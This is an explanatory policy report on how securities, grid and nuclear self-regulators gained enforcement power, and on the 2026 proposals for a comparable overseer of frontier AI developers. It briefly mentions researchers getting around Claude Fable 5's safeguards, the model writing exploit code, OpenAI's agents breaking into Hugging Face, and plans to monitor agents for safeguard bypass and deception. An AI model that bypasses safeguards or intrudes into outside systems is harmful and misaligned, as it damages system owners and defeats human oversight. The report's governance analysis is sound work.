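# Industry self-regulatory organizations with enforcement power as a check on AI developers

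## What an industry self-regulator is, and how FINRA, NERC and INPO gained their powers

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, paid for by an industry, that sets rules for the industry's firms and checks for or punishes breaches. The United States relies on such bodies in several fields that also have a government regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices the firms that buy and sell securities for customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) polices the companies that run the high-voltage grid, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and enforces its own safety rules.

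In 2026 these bodies, especially FINRA, became the templates for a proposed overseer of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists Google, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who wanted one. The existing bodies took a long time to reach their current form. FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC ten years after the stock market crash of 1929, and NERC existed for 39 years before it could fine anyone under federal law.

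### From voluntary codes to legal penalties

Self-regulation varies in strength. At the weak end, firms publish a voluntary code and promise to follow it, and nobody outside the firm checks. Under a certification scheme, an outside laboratory or auditor examines a product or a firm against a standard and grants a mark, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. The only penalty is to withhold or withdraw the mark, which hurts a firm badly if customers or insurers insist on the mark but very little otherwise. In a peer-review body such as INPO, experts drawn largely from other firms in the industry inspect each member and report what they find. No statute gives INPO the power to fine an operator or close a plant.

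A supervised SRO has legal backing. Thomas defines it as a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision, with mandatory membership, industry funding, and an agency that can direct or veto what the body does. FINRA fits this description exactly. NERC fits except that membership isn't mandatory, because federal law requires grid companies to comply with its standards whether or not they join. In both cases a firm cannot escape a rule by resigning, which is the practical difference between these bodies and weaker forms of self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that FINRA membership is nearly indispensable for most brokers, so expulsion may amount to exclusion from the securities industry.

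Federal securities law uses the term "self-regulatory organization" much more narrowly. The U.S. Code's definition covers national securities exchanges, registered securities associations and registered clearing agencies, plus the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board for a few purposes. Neither NERC nor INPO is an SRO in that sense, and Congress gave NERC's role a different name, "electric reliability organization". So calling a new body "an SRO for AI" in a bill would not give an agency the powers over it that the SEC has over FINRA. The bill's drafters would have to write in each power they wanted, as the drafters of the electricity law did.

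### Securities dealers and the Maloney Act

According to FINRA's *Our History*, traders in New York and Philadelphia agreed to common rules as early as the 1790s. The New York Stock Exchange and regional exchanges later set and enforced rules for their members, but dealers in the over-the-counter market, outside the exchanges, had no comparable system. In 1912, investment houses from across the country formed the Investment Bankers' Association of America, whose stated goals included protecting the investing public. The association had no enforcement power, and the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* says many members didn't want it to have any.

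The Depression changed some minds, and investor protection was only part of the reason. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let each industry write a code of fair competition with legal force. Over-the-counter dealers had been losing business to unscrupulous newcomers and secret rebates, and about 2,200 of them approved a code while 44 objected. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*, the code committee developed examinations to make sure that salesmen were qualified and trustworthy, and its regional officials worked to stop dealers from offering discounts that undercut the market. The examinations protected customers, but the campaign against discounts protected dealers from one another, presumably at customers' expense.

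In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act, and the code lost its legal force after about eighteen months. Businessmen in some other sectors were pleased, but the securities dealers tried to save what they had built. Administration officials asked the SEC, then a year old, to enforce the old code, but it favoured an independent self-regulator. Its chairman, Joseph P. Kennedy, wrote that as much as possible of the necessary discipline should be self-imposed. Meanwhile, a voluntary conference of dealers continued to operate, and by October 1937 it had agreed rules with the SEC. Neither side thought this voluntary arrangement was enough, and in January 1938 Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill, drafted largely by SEC staff, to give it a basis in law.

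The industry bargained hard over the bill's wording. A special committee, composed mostly of members of large firms, sought as much autonomy as it could get and wanted "violated" changed to "willfully violated". The industry had leverage because the SEC knew so little about the market. In June 1938 an assistant director of the SEC's trading division conceded that the agency lacked detailed information about over-the-counter trade practices and ought to hear from the industry before it made rules. The Maloney Act became law on 25 June 1938. It allowed associations of dealers to register with the SEC, write conduct rules that could go beyond federal law, and discipline their members under the SEC's supervision.

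Smaller firms feared domination by "large Eastern houses" and seriously considered forming their own regional associations. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, advised the organizers to build from the bottom up, and the SEC insisted on fresh elections for officers after registration so that every member would feel it had a real vote. On 7 August 1939 the SEC registered the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of the year. The Act's framers had expected several associations to register, but no other did so under the same section until 2001, and that one had a limited purpose.

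From the start NASD censured, fined and expelled members for misconduct, but under much lighter government supervision than today. Douglas, whom the Cato Institute quotes, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". After gaps appeared in the self-regulators' performance, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 to approve their rules, review their disciplinary decisions and write requirements of its own. Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers only in 1983, and a scandal over dealers' pricing on the Nasdaq market forced a reorganization of NASD in the 1990s. In 2007 NASD absorbed the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the combined body took the name FINRA. A proposal to copy FINRA would therefore copy a system that Congress has corrected several times since 1939.

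### The electric grid

On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario. At the time, utilities followed operating guides written by their own organization. A 1967 bill to create a national council on power coordination failed in Congress, but according to NERC's *Milestones* the proposal spurred the industry to set up its own council. The National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) opened on 1 June 1968, with nine regional organizations under it and no power over any utility.

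Compliance with NERC's standards stayed voluntary for decades, though the industry came to support mandatory rules well before the law changed. After a blackout in New York City in July 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary standards, but no administration ever used the authority. In 1987 NERC rewrote its guides to separate what a utility "shall" do from what it "should" do, although nobody could penalize a utility that ignored a "shall". In 1992 NERC's trustees declared for the first time that compliance should be mandatory. After two major blackouts in the West in 1996, some western utilities signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards, but these bound only the utilities that signed. A year after the blackouts, a Department of Energy task force and a panel of experts convened by NERC both concluded that an increasingly competitive electricity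 market needed mandatory rules, an independent self-regulator to enforce them, and an act of Congress to make that possible.

No such act had passed by 14 August 2003, when the largest blackout in North American history cut power to 50 million people. *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* (2003), in the trade magazine ENR, reported that NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told reporters that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. A joint US–Canadian task force investigated the blackout and published its report in April 2004. Its most important recommendation was that the US government make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

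Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 8 August 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o*, is a compact blueprint for a supervised SRO:

- FERC may certify one organization only. It must be independent of the companies it polices, while those companies have fair representation in the choice of its directors.
- The organization drafts standards. FERC approves them or sends them back, and it can order the organization to draft one on a particular subject.
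- After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the organization may penalize any user, owner or operator of the grid. FERC can affirm, change or set aside the penalty.
- FERC can also order compliance and impose penalties itself, without waiting for the organization to act. This is the government backstop, a public agency's power to review the SRO's work and to step in directly.

Congress also specified that the certified organization is not a federal agency, and that neither the organization nor FERC can use the section to order anyone to build new power plants or transmission lines.

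FERC certified NERC in July 2006. NERC had submitted 102 standards, 90 of them translated from its existing policies and requirements. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 102 and left the rest voluntary for the time being. Compliance with the approved standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The legal force came from Congress, and most of the rules came from the industry's own manuals. That division of labour is a large part of the model's appeal, and it depended on the industry having spent almost forty years writing those manuals.

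### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 partly melted a reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed fining the operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000, the most the law then permitted. President Carter's commission, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the operator's training for control-room staff had met the NRC's standards but that those standards were "shallow", as Time's *Energy* reported. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* therefore states that merely meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety. It recommended strict standards from the regulator and added that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence".

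INPO's *our history* dates the institute's formal establishment to December 1979 and presents it as a response to the Kemeny commission's recommendations. The industry had started planning it months earlier. *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*, an internal NRC memorandum (Mattson, 1979), reported that four industry groups had announced plans for a national institute on 28 June. By mid-August the organizers had an outline that called for a staff of about 200 and a programme of plant evaluations, and they were arranging regional meetings to seek the support of the utilities' chief executives. The Kemeny report, published at the end of October, added a presidential commission's endorsement and perhaps some urgency.

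William S. Lee, a utility executive and INPO's first chairman, told the NRC's commissioners on 11 March 1980 that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). INPO would therefore measure plants against the best performance in the industry and leave minimum standards to the NRC. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. INPO had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. An assessment on every nuclear utility funded INPO, and of the roughly 64 utilities that owed a share, 54 had already paid and none had refused.

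No statute gave INPO its powers, and none has since. Insurance provided some of the pressure to join that a statute would have. Mattson's memorandum recorded an expectation that utilities would have to take part in INPO to join a planned mutual insurance scheme. Lee told the commissioners that INPO would eventually certify which plants were eligible for a new industry-owned policy covering the cost of replacement power after an accident. Devanney, who writes a combative blog on nuclear power, claims that a US plant outside INPO would now find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. He offers little proof, but the 1979 and 1980 records show that the founders intended insurance to push utilities into joining. By making it expensive to stay out, they got much of the effect of compulsory membership without asking Congress for a law.

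### The accountants' case

Auditors of public companies had the opposite experience. Until 2002 they largely supervised themselves. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and a separate Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, monitored the programme. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Deloitte, one of Andersen's main competitors, had just finished a peer review of Andersen, which Andersen had passed.

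Congress judged that the arrangement had failed, and in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 it handed the oversight of public-company auditors to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, like FINRA, but the profession does not run it. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget, and no more than two of the five members may be or have been certified public accountants. Auditors had undergone formal peer review by experts throughout the old arrangement, which suggests that peer review alone does not explain INPO's standing.

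### Where the histories converge and part

Every transfer of binding power followed a public disaster, and in the securities, electricity and accounting cases a voluntary body already existed. NERC's record is the most informative of the three. The electricity industry followed largely the same voluntary rules under NERC for 35 years, and NERC's leaders had been calling for mandatory rules for more than a decade before the 2003 blackout. This isn't a clean test of voluntary rules, because competition was transforming the electricity business over the same period, but the task force that investigated the blackout firmly concluded that the rules should be mandatory.

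Two of the industries wanted binding rules. Over-the-counter dealers tried to save their code after the Supreme Court struck down the law behind it, and NERC's trustees called for mandatory standards thirteen years before Congress provided them. This is probably because voluntary rules put the firms that follow them at a cost disadvantage, so those firms gain when the rules are enforced on everyone. The auditors' leaders, however, resisted the 2002 legislation, and they ended up with the least control over their overseer.

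Getting a self-regulator working took longer when it needed a statute. Nuclear operators needed nobody's permission and founded INPO nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, while enforceable grid standards came almost four years after the 2003 blackout and far longer after they were first proposed. Industries that went through Congress gained penalties that bind unwilling firms, whereas INPO had to rely on its members' cooperation and on insurers. That arrangement has lasted more than 45 years, but every nuclear operator believed that one more accident could finish all of them, and not every industry shares that belief.

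Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that he expected the results of INPO's plant evaluations to become part of the public record. INPO instead came to treat them as confidential, which is now its biggest difference from the two supervised bodies, FINRA and NERC.

| | FINRA | NERC | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Maloney Act of 1938 and later amendments to the Securities Exchange Act | Section 215 of the Federal Power Act (2005) | None; utilities join by agreement |
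| Supervisor | SEC, which approves rules and can overturn penalties | FERC, which approves standards and can overturn penalties | None; the NRC regulates the plants separately |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which in practice can end a firm's securities business | Fines (up to $1 million a day in 2007) and limits on operations | No legal penalty; loss of membership, which can endanger insurance |
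| Are findings public? | Disciplinary decisions generally yes; routine examination reports no | Penalty notices generally yes; some cybersecurity details withheld | No; plant evaluations are confidential |

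## Who has proposed a self-regulator for AI, and how far the plans have got

As of early December 2026, no self-regulatory organization had authority over any AI developer. Five plans for one had appeared since April, and the plan closest to launch would create a voluntary industry body with no government supervisor. In that period, the US government forced one leading developer to take its best models offline and pressed another to change a model before release. Both actions gave the companies a strong reason to want a more predictable overseer.

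### Proposals from April to June

On 29 April, Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that voluntary restraint had already failed because of competition. His main example was Anthropic, which had dropped a safety pledge on new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while its competitors raced ahead. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency, compel every developer above a certain size to join an SRO, and make the Frontier Model Forum that SRO. The Forum was a safety group to which every major US developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged. The SRO could fine a developer, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. None of the plans that AI companies later proposed for an industry body went that far.

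At the start of June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before release. OpenAI responded on 2 June with a blueprint for a federal law that would make such reviews mandatory and assign them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause analysis for the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish its reviews on time. Khan also warned that the law would override state AI laws at once, while the tests meant to replace them might take years to develop.

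Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He proposed a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. The agency would test frontier models and could block or reverse the deployment of any that failed. This is the strongest of the companies' designs, because a public body could stop a dangerous release from the start without the developers' consent. It is also the hardest to adopt, because Congress would have to pass it, the agency would have to hire experts on government salaries, and the administration was hostile to anything that resembled licensing. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration.

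The plan that most resembles FINRA came from Google, also in June. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, funded by the industry and supervised by an agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Google cited FINRA and NERC as precedents. It also cited the American Medical Association, which is a poor precedent because it cannot stop anyone from practising medicine.

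A company would become a FARO member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, that would mean any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Google considers that measure crude and wants it quickly replaced by a test of what models can do, in particular whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

FARO's early work would be mostly procedural. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. The company could respond to the auditor's findings and plan corrections before the report became final, and only FARO would receive it. Audits of the models against common standards would come later. Google wrote that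 existing bodies of this kind enforce binding rules, but it listed no penalties for FARO to impose. It also confined FARO to national security and public safety, and left chatbots, privacy and most other consumer matters to separate laws. *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, argues that Google was thereby helping to define "what counts as an AI problem".

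### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within days Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls, which were written mainly for physical goods. TechCentral, a South African technology site, traced the order to Amazon researchers who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found security vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that its rivals' weaker models could do the same.

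The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight, presumably because it had no quick way to identify those users. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. OpenAI then made significant changes to its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive for the problems officials had identified. Officials weren't comfortable with the arrangement either, and privately admitted that a complete hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which called the two interventions "improvised regulation".

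These events matter for judging every later plan. If developers create a body to protect themselves from sudden government orders, it might make releases safer, but it would achieve their goal even if it only made releases predictable. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments look active.

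### Hassabis's design

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out the best-known plan. He had spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, the heads of rival laboratories and European officials. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States establish a standards body like FINRA, under federal oversight, on these terms:

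- The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on benchmarks, which it would update regularly. The rules would apply whatever a model's country of origin and whether or not its developer published it openly, and they would exempt models below the threshold.
- Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release".
- The body would test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs on matters of national security. It could also check whether AI agents tried to bypass their safeguards or showed signs of deception.
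- The industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.
- Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
- If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories.

Some of the wording in Hassabis's proposal is weaker than press coverage suggested. Kahn (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *A FINRA for AI?* that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release. Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company that submitted a model two days before release would still comply. TechCentral reported a majority-independent board, but Hassabis wrote only that the board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which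 one or two seats could satisfy. FINRA, by contrast, must have more public governors than industry ones.

The move from voluntary to mandatory testing is the least developed part of the plan. Hassabis gave no date for it and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted that there were practical reasons to start with a voluntary system but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, as well as independent audits. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A US market requirement would cover those that sell there, but not a model that a foreign government built for its own use.

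Rivals nonetheless welcomed the plan within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk described it as a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei agreed that outsiders should test models before release but wanted a federal agency to hold the power.

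### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, attributes the plan partly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The plan would create an independent regulator that reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wall Street firms, which feared AI-enabled cyberattacks, would help the AI companies set safety standards. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or exactly what the SEC would do.

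The SEC seems an odd choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held. Kahn explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. That is true only of self-regulators in the narrow sense of securities law, because FERC has comparable authority over NERC. The SEC's authority covers only securities bodies, so it would probably need a new act of Congress to supervise AI developers.

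The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three specialists, says a FINRA-like body under the SEC could be reasonable but would face a difficulty that FINRA never has. Testing a frontier model, unlike examining a stockbroker, may well produce national security secrets. A body with early access to every leading model would also become a prime target for spies. The paper adds that outside testers currently see only what each company chooses to show them, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time.

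The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator, but the order stalled. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The draft lost momentum after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

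Securities dealers in the 1930s also ran a voluntary body while they waited for a law, but the SEC was negotiating rules with them and drafting the bill. No one in the administration is known to have promised the AI companies a statute if their voluntary effort succeeds.

### The companies' own body

Pressure on the industry grew over the summer, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Hassabis replied by restating his proposal. Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

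On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its founders hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to run its own as well.

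SAFA is therefore a much weaker body than the one Hassabis described in July, though both plans take FINRA as their model. His body would test every frontier model, while SAFA might only set standards for other testers. More importantly, he planned to use federal oversight to move from voluntary tests to compulsory ones, and SAFA has no such means. Its enforcement powers remain unstated. INPO also has no statute behind it, but nuclear operators risk losing their insurance if they leave, and no comparable pressure on SAFA's members is known.

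SAFA's founders did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to face evaluation in the first round, though its standards could apply to them later if their models crossed its threshold. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Open-source developers worried that SAFA would let its founders write entry requirements for their competitors. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organization.

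The working group had discussed candidates to lead SAFA, including Krishnan, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. It had not formally approached all of them. In early October a news aggregator claimed that SAFA had formally launched, but no reliable report confirms this, so it still counts as a plan.

### The White House Accord

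Five days after the SAFA report, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, including for attempts to gain access to outside systems;
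2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them;
3. an independent external auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Each of the four layers is either internal to a single company or under contract to it. The signatories' only collective commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards. The Accord has no common inspector and no sanctions, and it leaves legislation for later. It is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Hassabis's, which may be why Meta and Nvidia signed it after opposing the draft order.

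Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December, and each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. These are the most concrete commitments from any of the year's efforts, but a company that misses a date faces embarrassment and no legal penalty. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February and could reopen the question of regulation.

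Companies also made voluntary promises abroad. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other developers joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, but Google, Meta and the US government had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 4 December, King Charles III launched a set of AI principles with industry backing. They were not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis was their most prominent supporter in the industry. He had given up the day-to-day running of Google's AI work in August and become DeepMind's chair.

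### Licensed verifiers and government testing

Some lawmakers would rely on independent inspectors and leave the industry out of standard-setting. California's SB 813, as it stood in April, would have created a state commission to set standards and license "independent verification organizations". Developers that passed verification would gain some protection from liability. Thomas objected that the commission would lack the technical knowledge that developers keep to themselves, and that a developer in a hurry could skip verification because it was optional. In the bill's favour, developers would not write their own standards, and the liability protection would give them a reason to take part that SAFA, as reported, does not offer. But developers would presumably choose and pay their verifiers. The three specialists who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations compared company-funded evaluators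 to the credit-rating agencies, whose reliance on fees from the firms they rated damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

California has since enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require third-party evaluation and stronger internal risk management and corporate governance. Several of its requirements overlap with the Accord, so passing it would make some of the companies' promises legally binding.

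Advocates of a FINRA for AI tend to overlook a practical argument for direct government testing. A government office would struggle to police the more than 3,000 firms that FINRA oversees, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Khan suggested that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private network of assessors built from scratch. CAISI was poorly prepared to do this testing, however. The administration replaced its original choice of director because he had worked for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. CAISI's tests also remain voluntary.

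### Powers proposed and powers in force

The main plans differ most on whether a developer could refuse to take part and whether anyone could stop a release.

| Plan | Government supervisor | Must developers take part? | Could it stop a release? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | A new federal agency | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes | Needs an act of Congress |
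| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI would do the testing itself | Yes | No | Needs an act of Congress |
| Amodei's agency | The agency would itself be federal | Yes | Yes | Needs an act of Congress |
| Google's FARO | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Yes, after developing a frontier model | Not specified | Proposal only |
| Hassabis's standards body | Federal, agency not named | Not at first | Not at first; later, models would have to pass its tests | Proposal only |
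| Bessent's plan | SEC | Not reported | Not reported | No launch; a draft order for a public-private regulator stalled |
| SAFA | None | No | No such power reported | Founders hoped to launch by early 2027 |
| The Accord | None | No | No | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

Governments hold the powers that bind AI developers today. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, is in force and carries penalties. The federal government has shown that it can use its export-control powers to take a model offline within days. A standards body would leave those powers in place, so a developer could pass all of the body's tests and still receive an order like the one in June. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called that order "a standing policy tool" for use against any laboratory that "becomes inconvenient".

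## Compelling every developer to join, and what antitrust law allows if they need not

A developer that dislikes an industry body's rules can ignore them unless something forces it to take part, and SAFA has no such mechanism. Congress solved this problem for brokers by making membership compulsory, and for grid companies by making the rules binding whether or not they are members.

### How the law binds brokers and grid companies

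Section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act forbids registered brokers and dealers from trading securities unless they belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to general brokers. The main exception covers firms that trade only on a stock exchange of which they are members, because the exchange polices them. Until 1983, a broker could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and have the SEC supervise it directly. Congress removed that choice, and the SEC can now sue a broker that deals with the public and refuses to join, or revoke its registration.

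The law also requires FINRA to admit any registered broker that meets its published standards. A rejected applicant can appeal to the SEC. Without the admission requirement, established firms could use compulsory membership to shut out new competitors.

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act applies, regardless of membership, to every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system, including city-owned and federal utilities that FERC otherwise barely regulates. NERC keeps a register of the companies its standards cover and can add a company without its consent. A company can appeal its listing, ultimately to FERC, but if it simply ignores NERC, the standards still apply and NERC can still fine it.

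Firms have found ways to operate outside both systems. The SEC long exempted exchange members from joining FINRA if they did limited business away from their own exchange, a rule written for floor traders. High-speed trading firms later used the exemption to trade huge volumes across many markets, and the SEC narrowed it only in 2023. Much of the retail business also moved from brokers, who charge commissions, to investment advisers, who charge fees and whom FINRA does not oversee. SEC staff reported in 2011 that a typical adviser could expect an examination less than once every 11 years. Customers had good reasons to prefer fees, so the shift wasn't simply evasion, but it moved a lot of money to firms that regulators rarely examined.

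New technology left a gap in NERC's coverage. Its size thresholds suited large conventional power stations, and many solar farms, wind farms and battery plants fell below them. Each mattered little alone, but together they came to provide a large share of supply. In November 2022 FERC ordered NERC to start registering the owners of smaller plants, a process due to finish in 2026. An AI regulator should expect similar gaps, since AI models change much faster than power plants.

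### Where to draw the line for AI

Thomas would start by covering any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful of models exceed. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 70 million hours to reach 10^26. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. No company would reach this threshold by accident, and a regulator can check for it in computing bills before the model exists.

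The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, far below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and recover much of its ability with much less computation.

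Revenue is the obvious alternative to a compute threshold. California's SB 53 combines the two, applying its heaviest duties only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Anthropic's framework also uses company-level financial triggers. These tests spare small firms, but they miss a well-funded laboratory with no product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything.

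Capability tests measure the right thing, and both Google and Hassabis want to rely on them. But a regulator has to test a model before it knows whether the rules cover it, and a developer could avoid looking for a capability that would bring it under the rules. The best approach is probably to use computation to decide which developers must submit models for testing, and the test results to decide which further duties apply. Thomas would also let the supervisor designate companies case by case, to catch any that structure themselves to stay just under the threshold.

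Who can change the boundary matters just as much. Thomas gives that power to the supervising agency because existing members would have an interest in setting the boundary to suit themselves. The Cato Institute starts out more sceptical but reaches the same conclusion, and would have CAISI define the capability thresholds. According to 李, SAFA's founders instead plan for SAFA itself to write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a large say in whether Meta's next model counts as a frontier model.

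### Foreign and open-weight models

A rule that binds only American developers would cover a shrinking part of the risk. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify, and many of these models come from China. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026). If that estimate is right, a self-regulator that could not reach open-weight models would control a dangerous capability for perhaps four months before something similar became available elsewhere.

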